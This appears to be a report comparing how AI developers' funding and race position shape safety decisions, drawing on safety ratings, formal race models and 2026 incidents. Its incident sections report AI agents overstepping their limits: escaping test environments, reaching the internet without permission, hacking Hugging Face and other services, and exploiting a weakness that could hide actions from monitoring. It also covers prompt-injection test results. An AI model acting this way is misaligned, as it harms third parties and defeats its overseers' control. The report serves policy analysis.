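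Google also did best on a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 per cent against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. An Nvidia model did worst, at 94.3 per cent. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7 per cent for a model from Moonshot, a Chinese developer.

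Google had the best results for prompt injection and Nvidia had the worst, although both fund their AI models with revenue from other products. Whether anyone can download a model was a better predictor than how it is funded, and downloadable models generally did worse than those that developers keep on their own computers. Nvidia came last on this test even though it helped to develop 12 of the tracker's tests, which is some evidence that Gray Swan did not favour its partner.

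Developers can also earn money by fixing the faults these tests measure, because customers don't want a model that fakes its work or obeys instructions in a stranger's email. A good result is therefore weak evidence that a developer would also pay for tests that bring in no sales, such as tests of whether its model helps people make weapons.

### Companies that did not answer

The five developers that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey ranked in the top five in the Summer 2026 edition of its safety ratings. They averaged 1.83 points, compared with 0.58 for the four that did not answer. According to Fortune (2025), five of eight companies answered the survey for the previous edition.

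Answering the institute's questions earns credit directly, because it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, answering would add at most about 0.07 points to the overall score, far too little to explain the gap. What a company says in its answers can matter more. Meta and Google DeepMind, for example, have not published a full whistleblowing policy, but they gave the institute details that its reviewers could credit. When a company neither publishes its practices nor answers questions, reviewers have little to grade. Some reviewers wrote that there was not much to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral.

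Careful companies may also be more willing to answer, so a failure to answer may be a sign of less care. But neither founder-dependent developer answered, so their average of 0.56 partly measures secrecy. Poor results on safeguards that anyone can test, such as DeepSeek's in the US government's 2025 tests, are better evidence against them.

### The raters' own views

The Future of Life Institute wants governments to regulate AI, and its ratings support that case. When the Winter 2025 edition came out, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told the Los Angeles Times that the lack of regulation had put AI companies in "a race to the bottom". OpenAI replied that it rigorously tests its models, internally and with independent experts, and Google DeepMind pointed to its framework for severe risks.

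Several reviewers also hold strong opinions. Sneha Revanur runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger called the companies' lack of credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the index. Harsh reviewers would lower every company's grade but not necessarily change the ranking. The reviewers also criticised the top-ranked company, Anthropic, for "questionable military engagements".

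One indicator gives credit to leaders who publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, which could affect the comparison between funding models. Anthropic's leaders do so often, while the reviewers criticised Mistral's for playing the risks down. A developer can lose points because it sincerely considers a danger small, even if it hasn't skipped a test to save money.

Under another indicator, labs earn credit for a legal structure that puts safety before profit, which favours independent labs with a public mission whether or not the structure works in practice. Anthropic received a B for governance and OpenAI a C, both higher than any Big Tech division. These scores would be partly circular evidence that a safety mission protects a lab from its investors, because the reviewers had already credited the lab for having that mission.

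### Good grades under pressure

Safety grades measure a company's conduct, not the pressure on it to cut corners. Anthropic and OpenAI have depended more on investors than Google DeepMind or Meta, yet they have the two highest scores. Pressure from investors may be weaker than it seems, or the companies' leaders may have resisted it. Both companies might also have scored higher with a rich parent company. DeepSeek, by contrast, received an F when it had no outside investors.

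The next editions of the index will cover Anthropic as a listed company while OpenAI is still private. If Anthropic's grade for risk assessment fell and OpenAI's stayed the same, that would be some evidence that being listed had made Anthropic less careful.

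## How differently funded developers responded to the agent incidents of 2026

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index came too early to cover a series of incidents with AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all learned that their agents had reached outside computer systems without permission during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent labs, while Google and Meta are Big Tech companies. Because all four learned of similar incidents in the same year, we can compare how they responded.

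### The incidents

The most serious incident began on 9 July, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computers. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests. According to OpenAI, the agents communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services.

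Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, according to the blogger Philipp Dubach. Three days later, before it knew who was responsible, it disclosed the attack and said it had informed law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI discovered its agents had compromised its own research systems and shut down a service it used for training. The next day OpenAI announced that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). Because the break-in was already public, OpenAI could decide only whether to admit its own role.

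Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a mistake in another organisation's test environment, which let Claude models reach the internet and gain access to real computer systems. The UK AI Security Institute reported a fourth case on 4 August. It had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model then took actions that nobody had authorised. In all four cases the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking.

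In September an OpenAI agent escaped again, this time during training, and reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

There is much less information on Big Tech. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* names Google alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as a company whose AI has misbehaved, but does not describe what happened at Google. In the table, an asterisk again marks an entry based on general knowledge.

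| Developer | When it happened | When the company learned of it | How it became public | What it paused or delayed, and for how long | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (July) | 9–13 July | By 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July | Some training of models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest runs for longer | An estimated $4–15 million in computing for the investigation; delays to research |
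| OpenAI (September) | By 20 September | By 20 September | OpenAI's own disclosure, in late September | Training of its most capable models, for 11 days | A large but unstated amount of computing for security tests |
| Anthropic | From April* | By 30 July | Its own disclosure on 30 July; the UK institute reported a further case on 4 August | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments, for several weeks* | 150 engineers moved to security |
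| Google | 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | 2026* | Unclear | Unclear | A Muse model*, for an unclear period | Unclear |

The table leaves out xAI because we know of no confirmed incident of this kind there. xAI's agents may have stayed within their permitted limits, or xAI may not have looked for such incidents or may not have disclosed them.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

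After the July attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It checked each project before letting the work resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Fortune reports that the pause lasted two weeks and that the largest planned runs were still on hold on 18 August. Smaller training runs and work on products continued.

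OpenAI said that its new security measures had come at "great cost". Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI spends $15 million in less than two hours. A delay to its next models would cost far more. If the pause made them two weeks late, and new models brought in all of OpenAI's growth of about $250 million a week, the company would lose about $500 million in sales, which is less than 5 per cent of its third-quarter operating loss.

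The pause did not keep OpenAI's flagship off the market for long. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about six weeks after admitting its part in the attack, and claimed that the model surpassed Anthropic's best (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). We don't know how much earlier the model would have launched without the pause.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the second pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its training environments. Business Standard reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected those environments to the outside. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training without any internet access. It built an offline collection of web pages for its agents to practise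 on, and says that training does not need the live internet. If that is true, the restriction does little to hinder training, and OpenAI could have adopted it before July.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found other problems in a trial review earlier in 2026, including a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings in October. By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

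### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a nearly finished model, because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). These faults resemble the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, in which agents went far beyond their task.

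OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later. It kept selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so it lost only the extra sales that a better model would have brought. OpenAI's revenue averaged about $770 million a week in the third quarter. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised that by 5 per cent, OpenAI lost about $270 million in revenue over the seven weeks.

OpenAI continued some launches during those weeks. It upgraded Sol, its cheaper model, to GPT-6.1 at its developer conference, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. At launch, GPT-6.2 Astra was 20 per cent cheaper to use than GPT-6 Astra. Bloomberg notes that this launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut and while OpenAI was raising money. The timing therefore suited OpenAI both in competing with its main rival and in dealing with its investors.

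The extra time may have improved the model. In Gray Swan's tracker, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes in its tasks less often than any other model. However, the tracker has no result for GPT-6.1 Astra to compare it with, and a model that doesn't cheat on a task may still exceed its authority.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is better evidence of caution than the training pauses, because the company acted on a test result before the public could use the model. But it did so days after a second escape, when another accident would have been especially embarrassing, so the decision may not predict how OpenAI will act under less scrutiny.

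### Anthropic's halted tests and later training delay

Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills for several weeks and paused the training environments it considered riskier. On 31 August it announced that testing would resume and that it was moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. That is about 3 per cent of its staff. Moving people from safety to products is one way to cut corners on safety, and Anthropic did the reverse. It also planned an independent review by METR, which had already published a review of the OpenAI incident.

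Anthropic made a larger sacrifice later, when it delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model against theft and bring its behaviour closer to what people intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company as saying that no incident prompted the delay. If so, the delay is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than anything it did in August. Anthropic calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

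Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, objects that outsiders can't check any of this, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. It accepts that the schedule probably changed, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

The delay also did not hurt sales around the listing. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. A late start to training affects customers only months later, when the next model would have been ready. In the meantime, Anthropic could use some of its scarce computing power to serve customers. But it restricted some newer models until it had better protection against misuse, which could reduce sales sooner.

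Investors did not visibly punish Anthropic. Tech Trenches reports that its shares rose about 7 per cent on 30 November, the day news of the delay spread. However, MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global stock indexes that day, so funds that track them had to buy the shares. The prospectus had also disclosed the delay a month earlier, so investors may already have taken it into account.

### Delays and releases at Meta and Google

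Meta delayed one of its Muse models, and Mark Zuckerberg cited safety and security concerns. The delay fits the argument that a company with a large advertising income can afford to wait. But OpenAI also held back a model that autumn, despite its heavy losses. To compare the two decisions, we would need to know how long Meta waited, how finished its model was and what its tests had found.

Google limited access to Gemini 4 Argon in the autumn, but it is unclear whether it did so because of its own incidents or whether it paused any training. Mowshowitz reports that by mid-November it had released two more models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon. Neon scored only one point below GPT-6.2 Astra on an index of general ability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new models that month, despite any earlier pauses or restrictions.

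### Amodei's call for a slowdown

On 12 September Dario Amodei called on developers to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown that a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked every frontier developer to act as though the attack had happened to it.

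Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei argued that if developers slowed down together, they would gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The testing calculation supports this. When every developer waits, none falls behind the others, and customers have no better product to switch to. Delay therefore costs every developer less, and the reduction is probably largest for the independent labs.

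Sam Altman, who had postponed OpenAI's listing the day before, agreed with Amodei and promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Zuckerberg did not think an industry-wide slowdown was necessary. Amodei's supporters included leaders from all three funding models, and the two Big Tech companies, Google and Meta, disagreed.

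Supporting a slowdown also committed developers to little unless a government was ready to organise one. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Alberto also notes that some readers took the essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. That motive could not explain Altman's support, since he had just postponed his own company's listing. Promising to give evaluators access carried more risk, because they might find something embarrassing.

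### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists what each company agreed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop them from entering other systems;
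- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this.

The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does not limit how fast developers move. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also names no common auditor and sets no testing method.

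Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). His praise is consistent with his view of a slowdown, since the accord calls for checks rather than delays. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

Independent labs, Big Tech companies and a founder-dependent developer all signed the same document, so their signatures are no evidence of the effect of funding. Their conduct afterwards could be better evidence. The board committee will be hardest to take seriously at SpaceX, because Musk controls the company. An outside auditor would matter most at developers that have told outsiders little about their testing.

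### The second essay

Amodei returned to the subject in an essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's listing. He presented it as a sequel to the September essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the overall pace of development. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the government could block unsafe models, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

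Tech Trenches reports that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. This self-imposed wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants the law to require. The difference makes sense if rivals are the main source of pressure, because a company that waits alone loses ground, while a law would hold everyone back. But Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt from the rule.

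Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Congressman Greg Casar replied that lawmakers should ban AI too powerful for people to control. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the proposals but doubts they would bind a developer that wanted to evade them. He thinks any of xAI, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without taking it seriously.

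Mowshowitz also finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. But evaluators now work inside both companies. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has proposed measuring the pace of progress by how well its models predict text before further training. A shared measure would make it easier to tell whether a developer had slowed down.

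### How much the pauses reveal about funding

OpenAI's long list of pauses partly reflects how much it had to fix. Amodei describes the incidents at other companies, including his own, as similar to OpenAI's but less severe. He runs OpenAI's main rival, so he has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's agents did break into five services and compromise the company's own research systems. A developer with a smaller incident could respond just as responsibly with a shorter pause.

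The independent labs may also have found more incidents because they had more capable agents, ran more hacking tests or searched their records more thoroughly. OpenAI could notify more than 100 organisations only because it had reviewed what its agents had done. A developer that never reviewed its agents' activity would have fewer incidents to report and less reason to pause.

A pause after an accident is also poor evidence of care beforehand. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an accident, even a company that cares only about money may test for longer, with no change in its funding or values, because it has learned that it underestimated the danger.

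The incidents count against the claim that an independent lab can't afford to stop. OpenAI paused its most important training and shelved a flagship model while it was raising money. It still had money from its March round, and its investors might have feared another attack more than a late product. Anthropic delayed its next model just before and after selling shares to the public, when it had more cash than ever. Neither lab was about to run out of money, which is when pressure from investors should be strongest.

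A fairer test would compare what each developer did when its agents first behaved suspiciously, before any outsider had noticed. OpenAI, an independent lab, included such warning signs in its technical report. If Google and Meta published the dates of their early warnings and how their managers responded, we could see whether developers with a rich parent company acted sooner than OpenAI did.

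## Whether race position explains more than the source of funds

Google held back its chatbot technology while it felt safe from rivals and rushed out Bard once it felt behind, although advertising funded the company both times. This suggests a competing explanation: developers cut corners when they are behind or closely pursued, regardless of who funds them. If so, a developer's conduct should change when its position in the race changes, and stay much the same when only its funding changes.

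Askell and colleagues expect a front-runner to have less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. Formal models make this idea more precise and show where funding could still matter.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so more safety slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, there is a disaster and every team's payoff is zero.

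A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a loser, so e is the share of the prize that a team misses out on by losing. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Its expected payoff from winning is then just under s − D. If it accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays if:

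s − D > (1 − e)s, or s > D/e

The leader can set its safety level as high as D/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If D is larger than e, the leader can choose full safety. This matches the paper's result.

With a lead of D = 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If e falls to 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.5. The follower could then win with a safety level and payoff of just under 0.3, but it already expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from losing.

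Doubling the lead improves safety as much as halving e. Risk also rises with the number of teams. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula puts the average chance of disaster with two teams at 67 per cent when e = 1 and 35 per cent when e = 0.4. With five teams, the figures are 83 and 60 per cent.

### Where funding enters the race

The model has no investors or parent companies. This report interprets race position as setting D and funding as affecting e. A lab whose only business is AI may not survive losing, so its e is close to 1. If they lost, Google would still have its search engine and Meta its social networks, so their e should be lower. On this reading, both explanations are partly right, because safety depends on the ratio between D and e.

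However, Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same e. If e differs between teams, the derivation above depends only on the follower's e, because the leader is guarding against the follower's temptation to overtake. If D is again 0.2, a Big Tech leader pursued by a lab that would not survive losing could maintain a safety level of only 0.2. The same lab, if it were ahead of the Big Tech division, could maintain 0.5. An outsider comparing the two leaders would wrongly conclude that having a rich parent company makes a developer less careful.

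This result holds only if the teams know each other's capabilities. In another version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and each then weighs its own e when deciding how much safety to give up. Real developers are somewhere in between, because they can test rivals' released AI systems but not unreleased ones.

Funding ties between rivals also lower e. Google owns 13.4 per cent of Anthropic, so if Anthropic won the whole prize, Google would get about that share of it. This would reduce Google's e from 1 to about 0.87. If Anthropic were ahead by 0.2, its safety would then rise only slightly, from 0.2 to 0.23.

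Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study a stronger way of sharing the prize, in which every developer promises to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If they all pledge half, and regard money going to those causes as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, an e of 1 falls to 0.625. A leader ahead by 0.2 then chooses a safety level of 0.32 instead of 0.2. Such a pledge could reduce the pressure to cut safety corners without changing how anyone raises money.

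The causes are hard to separate for two reasons. Conviction can raise e as much as money can, since founders who think their rivals are reckless will see losing as a disaster even if they have no investors to satisfy. Funding also affects D, since Bova and colleagues describe capability as the product of talent, money and other resources. A lab that raises more can buy more computing power and get further ahead.

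### When the leader can slow down

The race in this model has a single finish line, and each team chooses its safety level only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond what safety research can handle, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

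In the model's cooperative outcome, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Both firms have identical finances, so their race positions determine which one pauses. This outcome exists only if the risk is high enough, and both firms race when the risk is low.

Cooperation also becomes easier when firms care more about distant profits. Funding might therefore affect cooperation, since a lab that may run out of cash next year has to care more about this year's income. Fudenberg and Koh don't model cash shortages, so this link is an inference from their result.

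The two models have opposite implications for openness. In the earlier one, teams take more risks when they learn how close their rivals are. In the later one, a firm that can hide its progress has more to gain from breaking a truce, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. The results differ because firms in the later model can react to each other. AI developers can too, since they release new systems every few months, so the later model is probably the better guide to whether public disclosure helps.

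### Why three equal labs hurry

Gan estimates how much each motive contributes when three identical labs race through the last stage before AI surpasses human scientists. The test is how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. If the three labs were bound by a common rule that served their joint interest, a reduction of 0.25 per cent a month would be enough. A racing lab demands about 8.3 per cent, made up of three parts:

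- 0.25 points because money later is worth less than money now;
- 0.50 points because each lab bears only a third of the danger its own speed adds;
- 7.5 points because arriving earlier improves its chance of winning the market.

In the main example, the racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, while labs under the common rule take 69 months and face a 6 per cent chance. Removing the contest for the market closes 91 per cent of that gap if it is the first change made, but only 39 per cent if the labs already bear the full danger of their own speed. With a starting risk of 25 per cent instead of 75, those shares fall to 69 and 20 per cent.

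These numbers illustrate a scenario. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs in the model would spend half their computing power on research, and did not observe how strongly labs actually respond to it. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of that half the other two motives do not explain.

The labs have no revenue, debts or investors, so money's small role is also an assumption. The discount rate is 3 per cent a year. If one lab were so short of cash that it discounted the future at 24 per cent a year, the same formula would give it a hurdle of 13.5 per cent a month, 6 points of it from the first two parts. The contest would still be the largest part, but only narrowly.

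Gan's model comes closest to testing funding when it varies how much of the labs' value depends on winning. A Big Tech division might resemble a lab with less at stake, because it would keep more of its value if it lost. Lowering the winner's prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent. Removing one of the three labs instead reduces it to 53 per cent. The stakes therefore matter about as much as the number of rivals in this model, although Gan lowers the prize for all the labs at once.

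The model also cannot show that race position matters more than funding, because all three labs start in the same position. It supports the broader claim that rivalry makes developers hurry.

### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people recruited online behaved in a race to develop a technology. Each participant played a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs.

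A safe choice moved the player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned more money straight away. After the fifth round, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. The player who was further ahead won 100 units, but every unsafe choice increased the chance of a setback that would wipe out the winner's earnings. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

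The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and neither held up. People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The findings about the race come from analyses the researchers designed afterwards, which are more likely to pick up chance patterns.

The clearest of these findings is that a player's odds of playing unsafe were roughly twice as high when the opponent had just done so. Even this effect was weaker, and fell just short of statistical significance, in the type of analysis the researchers had planned.

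The evidence on falling behind is less robust, and the paper's title overstates it. After rounds in which both players had chosen safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048). The result was no longer significant when the researchers did not control for each player's first choice (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis that did not separate rounds by what the players had just done, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe, perhaps partly because unsafe choices had put them ahead.

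The experiment cannot test the effect of funding, because every player had the same resources and nobody had to drop out for falling behind. A follow-up could give half the players a second income and eliminate any of the others who fell two steps behind. If the players who could be eliminated took more risks than players with a second income who were equally far behind, funding would matter separately from race position. The Future of Life Institute funded part of the original experiment.

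### The weakened promises to pause

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the weakened pause commitments at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta a "moving goalpost". They urged Anthropic to reverse the change it made in the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

That version took effect in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, because it did not want to slow down while others carried on.

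In April 2025, OpenAI said it may relax its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the danger had changed and announce the decision. Google DeepMind also said in its February 2025 framework that its use of the planned protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

The leaders of a Big Tech division and an independent lab have both publicly linked a pause to what their competitors do. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said he thought so. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange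 to introduce a model in which firms can permanently stop development. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does. If the firms have too little trust in each other's rationality, both continue until a disaster happens.

Later calls for restraint had similar conditions. The Future of Life Institute reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under "identical and verifiable terms". Neither company promised to pause before the others did.

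One developer could reduce the risk somewhat by slowing down first. In Gan's main example, if one of the three labs slows to the pace that a common rule would set, the other two cut the share of their computing power spent on research from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, only about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. The lab that slows down would probably lose the market.

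Anthropic's new condition closely resembles the two-team model, in which a leader can take more safety precautions only when D is large. But this resemblance does not show that race position explains which developers weakened a promise. Anthropic and OpenAI were near the front when the reviewers graded them and Meta was well behind, yet all three weakened one. A close race that affects every developer fits these facts better than either a developer's own position or its source of funds.

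The stated reasons also need some caution, because a company can blame its rivals more comfortably than its investors, especially in a document about safety. Still, a shortage of cash is a poor explanation for Anthropic's change, since its operations were close to breaking even in the first half of 2026. Google and Meta needed money even less.

### OpenAI's "code red"

In December 2025 OpenAI was in the position Google had been in three years earlier. After Google released Gemini 3, a strong new model, in November, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff and told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

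OpenAI postponed other projects, including its work on advertising, to free up staff. A lab that mainly wanted cash would have had good reason to continue that work, since advertising was a new source of income. Altman evidently considered it more urgent to catch up with Google. He may also have been thinking of investors, who would pay less for a company that had lost its lead.

The two alarms are worth comparing because Google, a Big Tech company, hurried when OpenAI, an independent lab, overtook it, and OpenAI later hurried when Google caught up. Google reportedly took a shortcut with Bard. OpenAI published safety results alongside GPT-5.2, and no tester is known to have complained publicly that the alarm cut the tests short. But Google was launching its first public chatbot in 2023, whereas OpenAI had three years of practice by the time of its own alarm, so the difference may have little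 to do with funding.

### Eleven release decisions compared

The next table classifies eleven decisions about releasing or testing a model. "Close" means the developer and its main rivals were roughly level or a few months apart. An asterisk marks a judgement or an entry based on general knowledge. The companies dispute several of the shortcuts, and some of the motives are uncertain.

| Decision | Funding model at the time | Race position | Outcome |
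|---|---|---|---|
| Google withholds LaMDA, 2021–22 | Big Tech division | No threatening rival | Held back |
| Microsoft tests an early GPT-4 in Bing, 2022 | Big Tech division | Behind in search* | Shortcut: safety board approved the test only afterwards |
| Google launches Bard, 2023 | Big Tech division | Behind | Shortcut: managers reportedly overruled a risk review |
| OpenAI launches GPT-4o, 2024 | Independent lab | Close | Shortcut: main risk tests squeezed into a week |
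| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Big Tech division | Close* | Shortcut: late model card |
| OpenAI releases o3, April 2025 | Independent lab | Close | Shortcut: testers reportedly had only days |
| xAI launches Grok 4, July 2025 | Founder-dependent (control, with outside money) | Behind* | Shortcut: test results six weeks late |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.2, December 2025* | Independent lab | Behind* | Hurried, but no known shortcut |
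| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Independent lab | Ahead | Held back |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Independent lab | Close | Held back |
| Google restricts Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Big Tech division | Behind | Held back |

Excluding GPT-5.2, whose outcome is unclear, the Big Tech divisions took a shortcut in three of five cases and the independent labs in two of four. Shortcuts were therefore about as common under one funding model as the other.

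Race position explains the decisions somewhat better than the source of funds does. Both developers without a threatening rival held their models back, while six of the eight that were behind or in a close race took a shortcut. But four of the ten decisions were restrained, so there is a 2 in 15 probability that both developers without a threatening rival would be among those four by chance.

The date of each decision separates the shortcuts from the restrained decisions even better. All six shortcuts happened before 2026, and all three decisions from 2026 were restrained, a split that would occur by chance only one time in thirty. By 2026 the models were more dangerous and governments were paying more attention, either of which could have made developers more careful. The pattern is limited to releases, since Anthropic weakened its pause commitment in 2026.

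The choice of cases could also skew the comparison. Journalists report hurried launches and companies publicise their own restraint, so the table omits dozens of ordinary releases that attracted neither kind of attention. Google and OpenAI account for eight of the eleven rows. Someone who already knows that a company hurried may also be quicker to classify it as "behind" in the race.

The best evidence that race position explains more than the source of funds is that Google changed its conduct after ChatGPT arrived, while its source of funds stayed the same. But Google also restricted Argon when it was behind, so being behind does not always lead a company to cut safety corners.

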